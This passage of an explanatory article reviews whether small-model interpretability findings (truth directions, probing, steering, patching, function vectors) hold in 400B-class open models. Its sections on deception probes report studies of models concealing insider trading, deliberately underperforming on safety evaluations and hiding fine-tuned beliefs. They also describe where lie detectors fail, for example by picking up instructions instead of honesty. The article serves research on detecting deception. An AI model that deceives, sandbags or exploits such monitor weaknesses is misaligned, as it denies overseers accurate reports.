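# Do interpretability findings from small language models hold in open models of 400 billion parameters and more?

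## What does it take to test a small-model finding on a 400B-class model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output, based on the numbers it computes along the way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. Some researchers take a network apart and try to work out what each piece does, while others start from a human concept, such as truth or refusal, and look for whatever corresponds to it inside the network.

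Many of the best-known interpretability claims are based on language models with a few billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). The largest downloadable models have several hundred billion, and some have more than a trillion. It is still mostly unknown how many of the small-model claims hold for them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, a review from early 2026, lists as uncertain even whether the methods transfer to the most capable systems. From here on, a *400B-class model* is an openly downloadable language model with about 400 billion or more total parameters.

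### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them. The vector that builds up at a token's position is called the *residual stream*. The numbers that the model computes at each layer while it processes a text are its *activations*. They change with every text, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

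A layer has two parts. Its *attention heads* move information between positions: when the model reaches the last word of "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a head can bring over information from the position of "Tower". Its *MLP block* (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what is already there. Researchers often credit these blocks with the retrieval of stored facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the arithmetic, which is simple once one leaves out the normalisation steps:

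$$m_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = m_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(m_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is its value halfway through the layer. The stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus the outputs of every head and MLP block so far, so an experimenter can read the sum, add a term to it, or swap in a value from another run.

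### Probing, steering and patching

*Linear probing* tests what information can be read from a model's activations. The researcher collects activations for texts with known labels, say a thousand true and a thousand false statements, and fits a linear classifier that scores each activation $h$ as $w \cdot h + b$. If the score also separates true from false statements that weren't used in the fitting, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", then the activations carry information about truth in linear form, and $w$ is a candidate *direction* for truth. The model may still not use that information. Sharkey and colleagues count this among the open problems with probes, and Barez and colleagues accept a probe as mechanistic evidence only if an intervention supports it.

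*Steering* is one such intervention. The researcher takes a vector $v$, picks a strength $\alpha$, and replaces the activation during the run:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

For example, adding a "refusal" vector can make a chat model turn down a request for a pancake recipe.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another run. The researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", then runs it on the Eiffel Tower sentence and overwrites one activation with its counterpart from the first run. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied activation encoded the city, or at least something that determines the city.

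A researcher has to fit the probe or steering vector again for the larger model. The residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide in Llama-3.1-8B and 16,384 in Llama-3.1-405B, so a truth direction from the small model has the wrong length. Equal width wouldn't help much, since separate training runs generally give the coordinates different meanings. The researcher also has to choose the layer and the steering strength $\alpha$ again. Layer 16 is halfway through the 8B model but an eighth of the way through the 405B model, and the right $\alpha$ depends on how large the activations typically are. Probes also overfit more easily at this width. A linear classifier in 16,384 dimensions can fit practically any labelling of 16,385 examples perfectly, so the researcher has to measure its accuracy on fresh examples.

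Patching every head takes far more compute in the larger model. The 8B model has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), and the 405B model has 16,128 (126 layers of 128). Patching each head once therefore takes about sixteen times as many runs, each on a model about fifty times the size. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of work on attention, describes manual head-by-head analysis as infeasible at such scale. It also suggests, more speculatively, that larger models may pack more features into the same activations, which would make any one feature harder to isolate.

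### The models, and what "400B" means

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, released in July 2024, is the simplest of the large open models to describe because it is *dense*, meaning that every token passes through all of its parameters. The Llama 3.1 family also includes models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with the same basic design, so a researcher can run one experiment at three sizes while little else changes.

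DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a *mixture-of-experts model*. Each of its expert layers has 256 alternative MLP sub-networks, called routed experts, and a small router picks 8 of them for each token. Each of these layers also has one shared expert that processes every token (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Each token uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. The first 3 of the 61 layers have no experts (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, *Assembly of Experts*, 2025). DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek built it on V3 without changing the architecture, so differences between the two models point to training.

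Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is even larger. *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026) lists it at about a trillion parameters in total, with 32 billion used per token.

The dimensions below come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and the DeepSeek-V3 report.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Layers | Width of residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 8B | 32 | 4,096 |
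| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 70B | 80 | 8,192 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405B | 405B | 126 | 16,384 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 671B | 37B | 61 | 7,168 |

DeepSeek-V3 has about two-thirds more parameters than Llama-3.1-405B but uses one-eleventh as many per token. It has fewer layers than Llama-3.1-70B, and its residual stream is narrower, so a probe on DeepSeek-V3 takes a shorter vector as input.

The MLP blocks show the same split. Each DeepSeek-V3 expert has 2,048 internal units. In each layer, a token passes through nine experts (eight routed, one shared), which have 18,432 units in total. That is between the 14,336 of Llama-3.1-8B and the 28,672 of Llama-3.1-70B. All 257 experts in a layer have more than 526,000 units, roughly ten times the 53,248 of Llama-3.1-405B.

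Whether the total or the active parameter count matters presumably depends on the finding. A claim about where a model stores facts may be sensitive to the total, since the facts have to be stored somewhere among all the experts. For a claim about the geometry of the residual stream, DeepSeek-V3 might resemble a mid-sized dense model. Nobody can settle this in advance. The label "400B-class" is a convention based on total parameters, and it covers models as different as Llama-3.1-405B, which is dense, and DeepSeek-V3, which activates only some of its experts for each token.

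Qwen3-235B, from Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion per token, so it is too small for the 400B class and serves only as a comparison. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its design as having 128 small experts per layer, with 8 active for each token and no shared expert. The comparison is useful because an effect that appears in both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B probably doesn't depend on a shared expert.

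### What counts as testing the finding again

The strictest kind of replication repeats the experiment on a larger model with the same texts, procedure and measure of success. This takes more than changing the model's name in the code. For example, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, illustrate their software with an edit to Llama-3.1-8B. They set three neurons in the MLP block of layer 16 (numbers 394, 5490 and 8929) to 10 at the last token of "The truth is the", and the model continues with "lie". Llama-3.1-405B also has a layer 16 with neurons of those numbers, so the same code could run on it without an error. But the output would mean nothing, because there's no reason to expect those neurons to do the same job in the larger model. A real repeat would apply the original search procedure to the 405B model and edit whichever neurons it finds.

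A researcher can also test the same claim by another method. For example, a small-model paper might find a truth direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, and a later study might fit a logistic-regression probe on a 400B-class model. If the probe succeeds, it supports the claim that truth is linearly readable, arguably more strongly than an exact repeat would, because the claim has held under two methods. A failure is harder to interpret, because either the new model or the new method could be the cause.

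Other papers run a tool on a very large model without testing any earlier finding on it. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) is a clear example. Its method describes activations as combinations of entries from a learned dictionary, and is meant as a less resource-intensive alternative to sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split activations into more interpretable features). The paper reports dictionaries for Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-405B, trained on a consumer graphics card from a million activations. But standard benchmarks were infeasible because collecting enough activations took too many resources. The worked examples are three dictionary entries from layer 40 of the *70B* model, which the paper describes as cherry-picked, and one of them responds to the word "How". The paper is decent evidence that the method can run on the 405B model, but it provides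 almost no evidence about what that model's features look like.

### Direct tests and indirect evidence

A *direct test* is an experiment that reads or changes the activations of a 400B-class model itself. *Indirect evidence* is a result from smaller models, or a trend across their sizes, that bears on what a 400B-class model would show. The two are easy to confuse in the literature.

An experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B can be mistaken for an experiment on R1 because of the model's name. It is one of the "distilled" versions of R1 that DeepSeek also released, a dense 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no experts, trained on R1's outputs.

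Another mistake is to treat a test of behaviour as a test of internals. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) covers some of the largest open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and the Kimi K2.5 to K2.7 series (about a trillion each). Its "probes" are factual questions, and the method estimates a model's size from its answers without examining its activations. Anyone can download these models, but they are newer than most of the interpretability literature, and experiments on their internals may not have been published.

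Studies of weights are a borderline case. Klagges and colleagues compared an updated DeepSeek-V3 with R1, both 671-billion-parameter models, one weight matrix at a time, and then blended the two into new working models. But the comparison concerns parameters, which stay fixed while the model runs. Testing a claim about activations requires reading or editing them as the model processes text.

Indirect evidence can still be good, especially when it comes from a model in the same family. For instance, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) uses Llama-3.1-70B and ten randomly chosen school mathematics problems from GSM8K for most of its main experiments. The 405B model has the same design with 46 more layers, so the 70B results suggest what to look for in it, but they don't show that it behaves the same way.

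Trends across sizes need more caution, because models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit (sets of components that jointly produce a behaviour) in six models. The type of attention predicted a circuit's shape more reliably than parameter count did. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share part of their computation, the circuits sat in one or two heads, and removing those heads broke the behaviour cleanly. In models of similar size with ordinary multi-head attention, the circuits were spread out and harder to disable this way. Someone comparing a few old small models with a few new large ones could easily have mistaken this difference for an effect of scale.

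The result is also weaker evidence about the 400B class than it might seem. All the Llama-3.1 models use grouped-query attention with 8 groups, but the number of heads per group rises from 4 in the 8B model to 16 in the 405B model. DeepSeek-V3 uses a third design, multi-head latent attention, so a comparison of the other two designs provides little evidence about it.

### How far research lags behind the models

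Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tried to measure the gap between the models that interpretability researchers study and the models that exist. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field by Ferrando and colleagues, then excluded surveys, software reports, papers without experiments on openly available transformers, and anything from before 2019. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects on which random guessing earns 25%.

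Among the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used no model that scored 40% or better, although far more capable open models were available for much of that time. The median openly released model had 2.7 times as many parameters as the median model under study in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as many in 2024.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a growing disparity. The ratio did grow from the first year to the last, but erratically, reaching 67.7 in one year and dropping to 4.8 in another. The survey covers only work cited in one review, and for some older models without a published MMLU score it uses a value from models of similar size. The bigger limitation is that the review first appeared in May 2024, two months before Meta released Llama-3.1-405B. The survey is therefore evidence that researchers habitually worked on small models, but it contains almost no information about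 how often they have studied the internals of a 400B-class model since.

There doesn't seem to be a newer count for the field as a whole. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract by the project's developers, still cites the same 184 papers and puts the MMLU gap between commonly studied models and the most capable systems at 40%. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models with data up to July 2025, found that BERT alone accounts for 30% of all results, and that four models, all from 2020 or earlier, account for 62%. Syntax researchers have their own reasons to use BERT, so the figure doesn't generalise to other subfields, but it shows how long a convenient model can stay in use.

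### Remote access to Llama-3.1-405B

The gap exists partly for practical reasons. Well-equipped laboratories can handle models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but larger models no longer fit on one machine. A 530-billion-parameter model, for example, needs about a terabyte of GPU memory at 16-bit precision. To study a model that large, researchers have to combine the experiment with code that splits the model across many chips. They often also quantize the model, which reduces its numerical precision and may affect the result.

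The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is meant to spare researchers that work. Northeastern University runs it with the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. The service keeps large models loaded and lets many people share them. Researchers write their experiments in its companion Python package, NNsight, specifying which activations to read, which to overwrite and what to replace them with.

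Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that NNsight turns the code into an *intervention graph*, a record of the requested operations and where in the model they apply, and sends it to the service. The service splits Llama-3.1-405B into shards across many GPUs. Each shard receives the full graph and applies it to its own parameters while the model runs. The service then gathers the results and returns only the values the researcher asked to save, so the huge intermediate activations don't have to be sent over the network.

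Probing, steering, patching and gradient-based methods all fit this format. Users can't change the stored parameters, because other people are using the same copy, but they can simulate a change within their own run. The published speed tests covered models of up to 66 billion parameters, and patching through NDIF added a roughly constant delay at every size tested.

NDIF's front page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, lists Llama-3.1-405B among the available models. Its *Get Started* page also mentions "DeepSeek-R1 models" but gives no sizes, so the phrase may refer only to the distilled versions and not the 671-billion-parameter original. Access is free for research and teaching, though *The Fabric* restricts the publicly funded hardware to people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. The same page recommends developing a method on a small model locally and then sending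 the same code to a large one. This removes most of the engineering from a direct test on Llama-3.1-405B, but the researcher still has to choose the layer, refit the direction and retune the strength for the larger model.

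## Do the largest open models represent truth along a single direction?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the original truth-direction experiments on Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 or any other 400B-class model. A truth direction is one of the easier claims to test on a new model, since the test needs just a list of true and false sentences, the activations they produce and a linear probe. Researchers have tested a related idea at that size, probes that detect lying, and these work fairly well, though detecting a lie is different from detecting a false statement. Even for models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, later work has made the case for a *single* direction weaker than it looked in 2023.

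### The original experiments

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used templates to build datasets of simple statements, each on a single topic. The statements include "The city of Baghdad is in China", "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They made further datasets by negating the city and Spanish sentences, or by joining two city sentences with "and" or "or". They chose facts that the models had almost certainly learned, so that a probe wouldn't fail just because a model hadn't learned them.

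Marks and Tegmark first used activation patching to find where to probe. They copied residual-stream activations from a run on a true statement ("The city of Toronto is in Canada") into a run on a false one ("The city of Chicago is in Canada"). In the 13B model, copying the activations at the last word and the full stop pushed the answer from FALSE towards TRUE. They concluded that the model gathers information about the whole statement at those positions.

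Their *mass-mean probe* needs no optimisation. It takes the average activation of the true statements, $\mu^+$, subtracts the average of the false ones, $\mu^-$, and scores a new (centred) activation $x$ by how far it lies along the difference:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the score into a probability. Logistic regression, the usual alternative, finds the boundary that best separates the training examples. The direction it learns may tilt away from the truth direction because this reduces interference from another feature.

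In Marks and Tegmark's tests on the 13B and 70B models, a truth probe trained only on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than" together) classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy, whichever probing method they used. They also checked whether the probes were just detecting how plausible a sentence is. In the 70B model, "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", so false negated sentences tend to be more probable than true ones. On such data, probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance, while truth probes remained accurate.

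Finally, they tested whether the direction affects what the model does. They asked the model to label Spanish statements TRUE or FALSE, and added $\theta$ to the activations of the false ones. If $D$ is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, and the star marks the run with the edit, the effect is

$$\frac{D^{*}_{\text{false}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

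A value of 0 means that the edit did nothing, and 1 means that the model called false statements TRUE as confidently as it does real truths. Subtracting $\theta$ from true statements gives the reverse test. These are the results for directions learned from city sentences and their negations:

| Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
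| Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The mass-mean direction is far more effective at 13B. At 70B, its lead is smaller in one test, and it is less effective in the other, so part of the original finding is already weaker at the largest size in the study. In a control on the 13B model, the mass-mean direction learned from likely and unlikely *nonfactual* text scored 0.70 in the false-to-true test, although it classified truth poorly. This may be because truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish sentences. The control result means that a causal effect on one dataset can't establish that a direction represents truth.

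### Why a probe can fail on the word "not"

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is +2 when the city and the country belong together and −2 when they don't, whatever the sentence claims. A probe trained on the two affirmative sentences below gets the direction $(1, 2) - (-1, -2) = (2, 4)$, while one trained on all four gets $(1, 0) - (-1, 0) = (2, 0)$.

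| Statement | Activation | Score, affirmative training | Score, training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first probe classifies every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly, because it has mostly learned the association between city and country. If the association coordinate shrinks from 2 to 1, the negated sentences all score 0, so the probe can't separate the true ones from the false. If it shrinks to 0.5, the probe classifies them correctly. Truth has a clean direction of its own in all three cases, and whether the probe transfers to negated sentences depends only on how strong the association is.

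In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separate along one direction, and their negations separate along the opposite direction. The two directions become roughly perpendicular in later layers and eventually align. For statements using "larger than" and "smaller than", the results depend on model size. The 7B model clusters them by surface details, such as whether the word "eighty" appears. In the 13B model, true and false statements separate along opposite directions for the two phrases, and in the 70B model they separate along a common direction.

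Other researchers had already doubted that a single direction fully represents truth. Li, Patel and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), fitted a second probe at right angles to the first and found that it still performed better than chance. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is universal* (2024), proposed two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that flips when the sentence contains a negation. The practical question is therefore whether any one direction works across many kinds of statement.

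### What "at scale" covered

Marks and Tegmark conclude that language models represent truth linearly "at sufficient scale". Their evidence comes from three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-405B is almost six times that size and belongs to a later family.

The trend isn't entirely smooth even across those three models. The 7B and 13B models both gathered information about a statement at its final punctuation, but the 70B model did so for the city sentences and not for the Spanish ones. Someone who used the 13B procedure on a 405B model and read only the activations at the full stop could therefore miss the information.

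Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to newer models in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

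| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

This is only weakly encouraging for a 405B model, because a probe counts as having "transferred" if its AUROC is above 0.5, even if it is barely useful. The 8B model also did as well as the older 13B one, which suggests that capability or training matters more than size. Bao and colleagues also link the result to capability. As a control, they tested a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements about animals, against 1.0 on the trained model, so they had detected something the model learned in training.

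How well a truth direction generalises also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative city sentences was nearly perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, the same probe had an AUROC close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, as in the worked example, but did well by the middle layers.

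Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of Bürger's two directions. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation accounted for about 0.38 and the general one for about 0.1. At layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33, and after that the general direction accounted for more. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so their two-dimensional picture may describe only one stage of the processing. Bao and colleagues also selected layer 12 for the base 8B model. Some of that model's failures on negation might have disappeared a few layers later, in which case the gap between 8B and 70B is partly due to the choice of layer.

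### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

Sentences that require the model to work something out are harder for probes than negation. Poulis and colleagues also tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". When the list had only two cities and the sentence claimed that both were in the country, a probe could separate true from false almost perfectly. The model can solve that version by checking two facts, without counting. But a probe trained on it had an AUROC of just 0.57 on the five-city version. A probe trained directly on five-city sentences reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about truth, but not along the same direction. Accuracy dropped once the list had three cities, and longer lists made little further difference.

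Probes showed a similar drop on arithmetic. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, worked on new equations of that kind but did worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. Even when trained on equations with two operations, the probe had an AUROC below 0.65 on those with three.

The truth direction also depends on the wording around a statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. Probes trained on one format often lost accuracy on the other. But adding the question helped probes trained on two-operation arithmetic, which had transferred weakly to simple facts without it, reach an average AUROC of 0.96 on those facts.

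In Llama-3.1-405B, a probe would very likely separate true from false statements about cities, and a direction learned from affirmative sentences would probably carry over to negated ones at a well-chosen layer. It is much less clear whether that direction would extend to counting. This limit on counting appeared in all four of the models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, but a model that counts more reliably might represent the result of a count more like an ordinary fact. None of these three studies included a mixture-of-experts model, so they provide weaker evidence about DeepSeek-V3, which is one.

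### False statements and lies

A probe for truth differs from a probe for lying, usually called a *deception probe*, in what it detects and how researchers train it. A model that reads "Paris is in Japan" processes a false statement without lying, and a model can also mislead a user with sentences that are all true. Marks and Tegmark explicitly excluded deception from their definition of truth, along with cases where the model gives a wrong answer because someone asked for one.

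The best-known example is *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and for one version they gave the model contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on more realistic behaviour, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations, and found AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

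*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) includes a rerun on the same model, with an AUROC of 0.963 on role-playing scenarios and 86.7% of deceptive responses caught at the 1% threshold. The training statements in that rerun were all true, and the contrast came from the instructions. The direction such a probe finds therefore doesn't come from the difference between true and false sentences.

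The catch rate is less reliable than the AUROC. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that the released code set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across responses, when it should have averaged over each response first. Correcting this lowered the catch rate on the role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so this error doesn't affect it.

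*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest reported trend with size among smaller models. Its probes, trained to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones, were at chance on 1.5B models and reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7B. On the reasoning versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they exceeded 90%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

Boxo and colleagues also counted the directions that carry information about deception. They repeatedly fitted a probe and removed its direction from the activations, and found about 20 usable directions in a 3B Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14B one. These counts are hard to reconcile with a single direction that holds all the information. They don't show that the larger model has a hundred separate representations of deception, though, since one property can leave traces in many correlated features.

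### Lie probes on Llama-3.1-405B

In a study of training, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) ran a direct test on Llama-3.1-405B. They fitted a lie detector to each of five Llama models, from 1B to 405B parameters, to find out whether a detector could select the responses that need expensive human review.

The detector is a logistic regression on the residual stream at the middle layer, read at the last token of the response. Its examples come from DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 scenarios. In each scenario, a system prompt gives the model some facts, including a sensitive one, and a user asks a question. Each scenario has two prewritten responses, one truthful and one deceptive. The detector's AUROC was above 0.98 at every model size and tended to rise with scale.

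That is good evidence that a linear probe can detect something closely related to deception in a 400B-class model. There were few runs at 405B, and the model's weights were quantized to 4 bits, though the same quantization made no difference to the detector at 8B and 70B.

The result is weak evidence about the effect of scale, because the 1B model had already passed 0.98. Boxo and colleagues got only chance accuracy from models 1.5 times as large. The most likely explanation for the difference is that DolusChat is easier. Its deceptive responses often leave out the sensitive fact, so a probe could score well by detecting whether the response discloses it. In one example from the 70B model, an activist asks how a protest is shaping up, and the response praises the speakers and the media coverage without mentioning that the activist's personal data has leaked. The detector gives this response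 the maximum score for deception, even though nothing in it is plainly false.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a second detector on 612 simple true and false statements taken from Marks and Tegmark. It caught lies in DolusChat reasonably well, but with more false alarms than the detector trained on DolusChat. They report its results only for the 8B and 70B models. Repeating the experiment on the 405B model would come closer than any work so far to testing the original truth direction at that size.

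### Lie probes on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models, including five mixture-of-experts models with at least 400 billion parameters: DeepSeek-V3.2, two versions of Kimi, and Z.ai's GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. They asked each model trivia questions that it could answer correctly, with system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying.

They compared two kinds of activation probe. One follows the Goldowsky-Dill method. For the other, which they call Did-You-Lie, they ask the model afterwards whether it lied and read the activations at its yes-or-no answer. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses classified as honest, so 0.5 is chance. The last three models are much smaller and are included for comparison.

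| Model | Goldowsky-Dill method | Did-You-Lie |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| GLM-5 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The probes clearly work on all five of the large models, but no better than on a good 30B model, and Kimi K2.5 only ties with a 4B model under the first method. Cooney and colleagues report a positive trend with general capability, as measured by a benchmark index (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector). Parameter count is a poor substitute for that index. Among the dense Qwen3 models, the first method scores 0.64 at 4B, 0.74 at 8B and 0.87 at 14B, but only 0.74 at 32B.

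The choice of training data can affect a probe's score as much as the choice of model. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the first probe on the more varied examples from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), its score rose from 0.85 to 0.91 on DeepSeek-V3.2 but fell from 0.89 to 0.76 on Kimi K2.5.

These numbers are also weaker evidence for a single direction than they appear. For each model, Cooney and colleagues searched over several layers and types of classifier, including a small neural network, which can pick up patterns that no single direction captures. The published scores don't show which type performed best on each model.

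### What the probes might be reading instead

In Cooney and colleagues' test, every lie comes with a prompt that encourages lying and every honest response with one that encourages honesty, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. They therefore fine-tuned 27B models to hide a belief without being prompted to, such as the belief that the user is a woman, and checked in the chain of thought that the models still reasoned from it. The median balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill method fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and that of Did-You-Lie from 0.81 to 0.65. Part of the Goldowsky-Dill drop comes from the classification threshold, since the method's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. They didn't fine-tune any 400B-class model in this way.

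von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, took on the instruction problem more directly, with Llama-3.3-70B and two Gemma models of about 30B. They had the models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and then placed the character's false answer and the ordinary true answer under the *same* character prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested could no longer tell the two apart. One can argue about whether a flat-earther's answer is a lie at all when the model is only playing a part. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as one if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

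Their other tests don't depend on that choice. In one, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two candidate answers are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A probe that has learned to detect obedience will score the second higher. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of three such tests. A new linear probe, trained on simple facts that included answers in conflict with the instructions, passed all three. So at 70B and below, the failures seem to come more from the probes' training data than from their being linear. The same bracket test would be easy to run on Llama-3.1-405B, where an AUROC of 0.98 on DolusChat doesn't show whether the probe detects honesty or disclosure.

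## Do the mechanisms for using information in the prompt carry over?

Truth probes mostly concern facts that a model learned in training. A model can also use information that appears only in the prompt, such as the pattern in a few examples or what a character in a story poured into a cup. Researchers have a fairly detailed account of how models do each. They explain learning from examples with *function vectors*, and the largest models in published tests of these seem to have about 70 billion parameters. They explain how models keep track of stories with a *lookback mechanism*, which they have tested on Llama-3.1-405B.

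### The antonym vector

Given the prompt "hot: cold, clean: dirty, big:", a language model will usually continue with "small". Picking up a task from examples in the prompt, while the model's parameters stay fixed, is called *in-context learning*. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for activations that encode the task itself ("give the opposite") and not just the words of one prompt.

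"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" starts with a crude method, tested on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The method averages the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, then adds this average at layer 12 while the model processes a new word without any examples. The model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. So the average encodes the task, but it also includes everything else the prompts have in common.

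To get a cleaner vector, they ranked the attention heads by causal effect. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over prompts with correct examples. Then they shuffled the answers ("hot: dirty, clean: cold, big:"), so that the examples no longer demonstrated anything, and replaced that one head's output with its average from the good prompts. The head's effect is the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

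$$\mathrm{CIE}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a$ is the head's average output, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's probability for $y$. If "small" has a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement, the head's effect is 0.06.

Todd and colleagues averaged these effects over many prompts and tasks and kept the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the highest scores. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task:

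$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}$$

The vector was built from 10 of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama-2-70B, about 2% in both cases. It was then added to the residual stream about a third of the way through each model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with vector | No examples | None, with vector |
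|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

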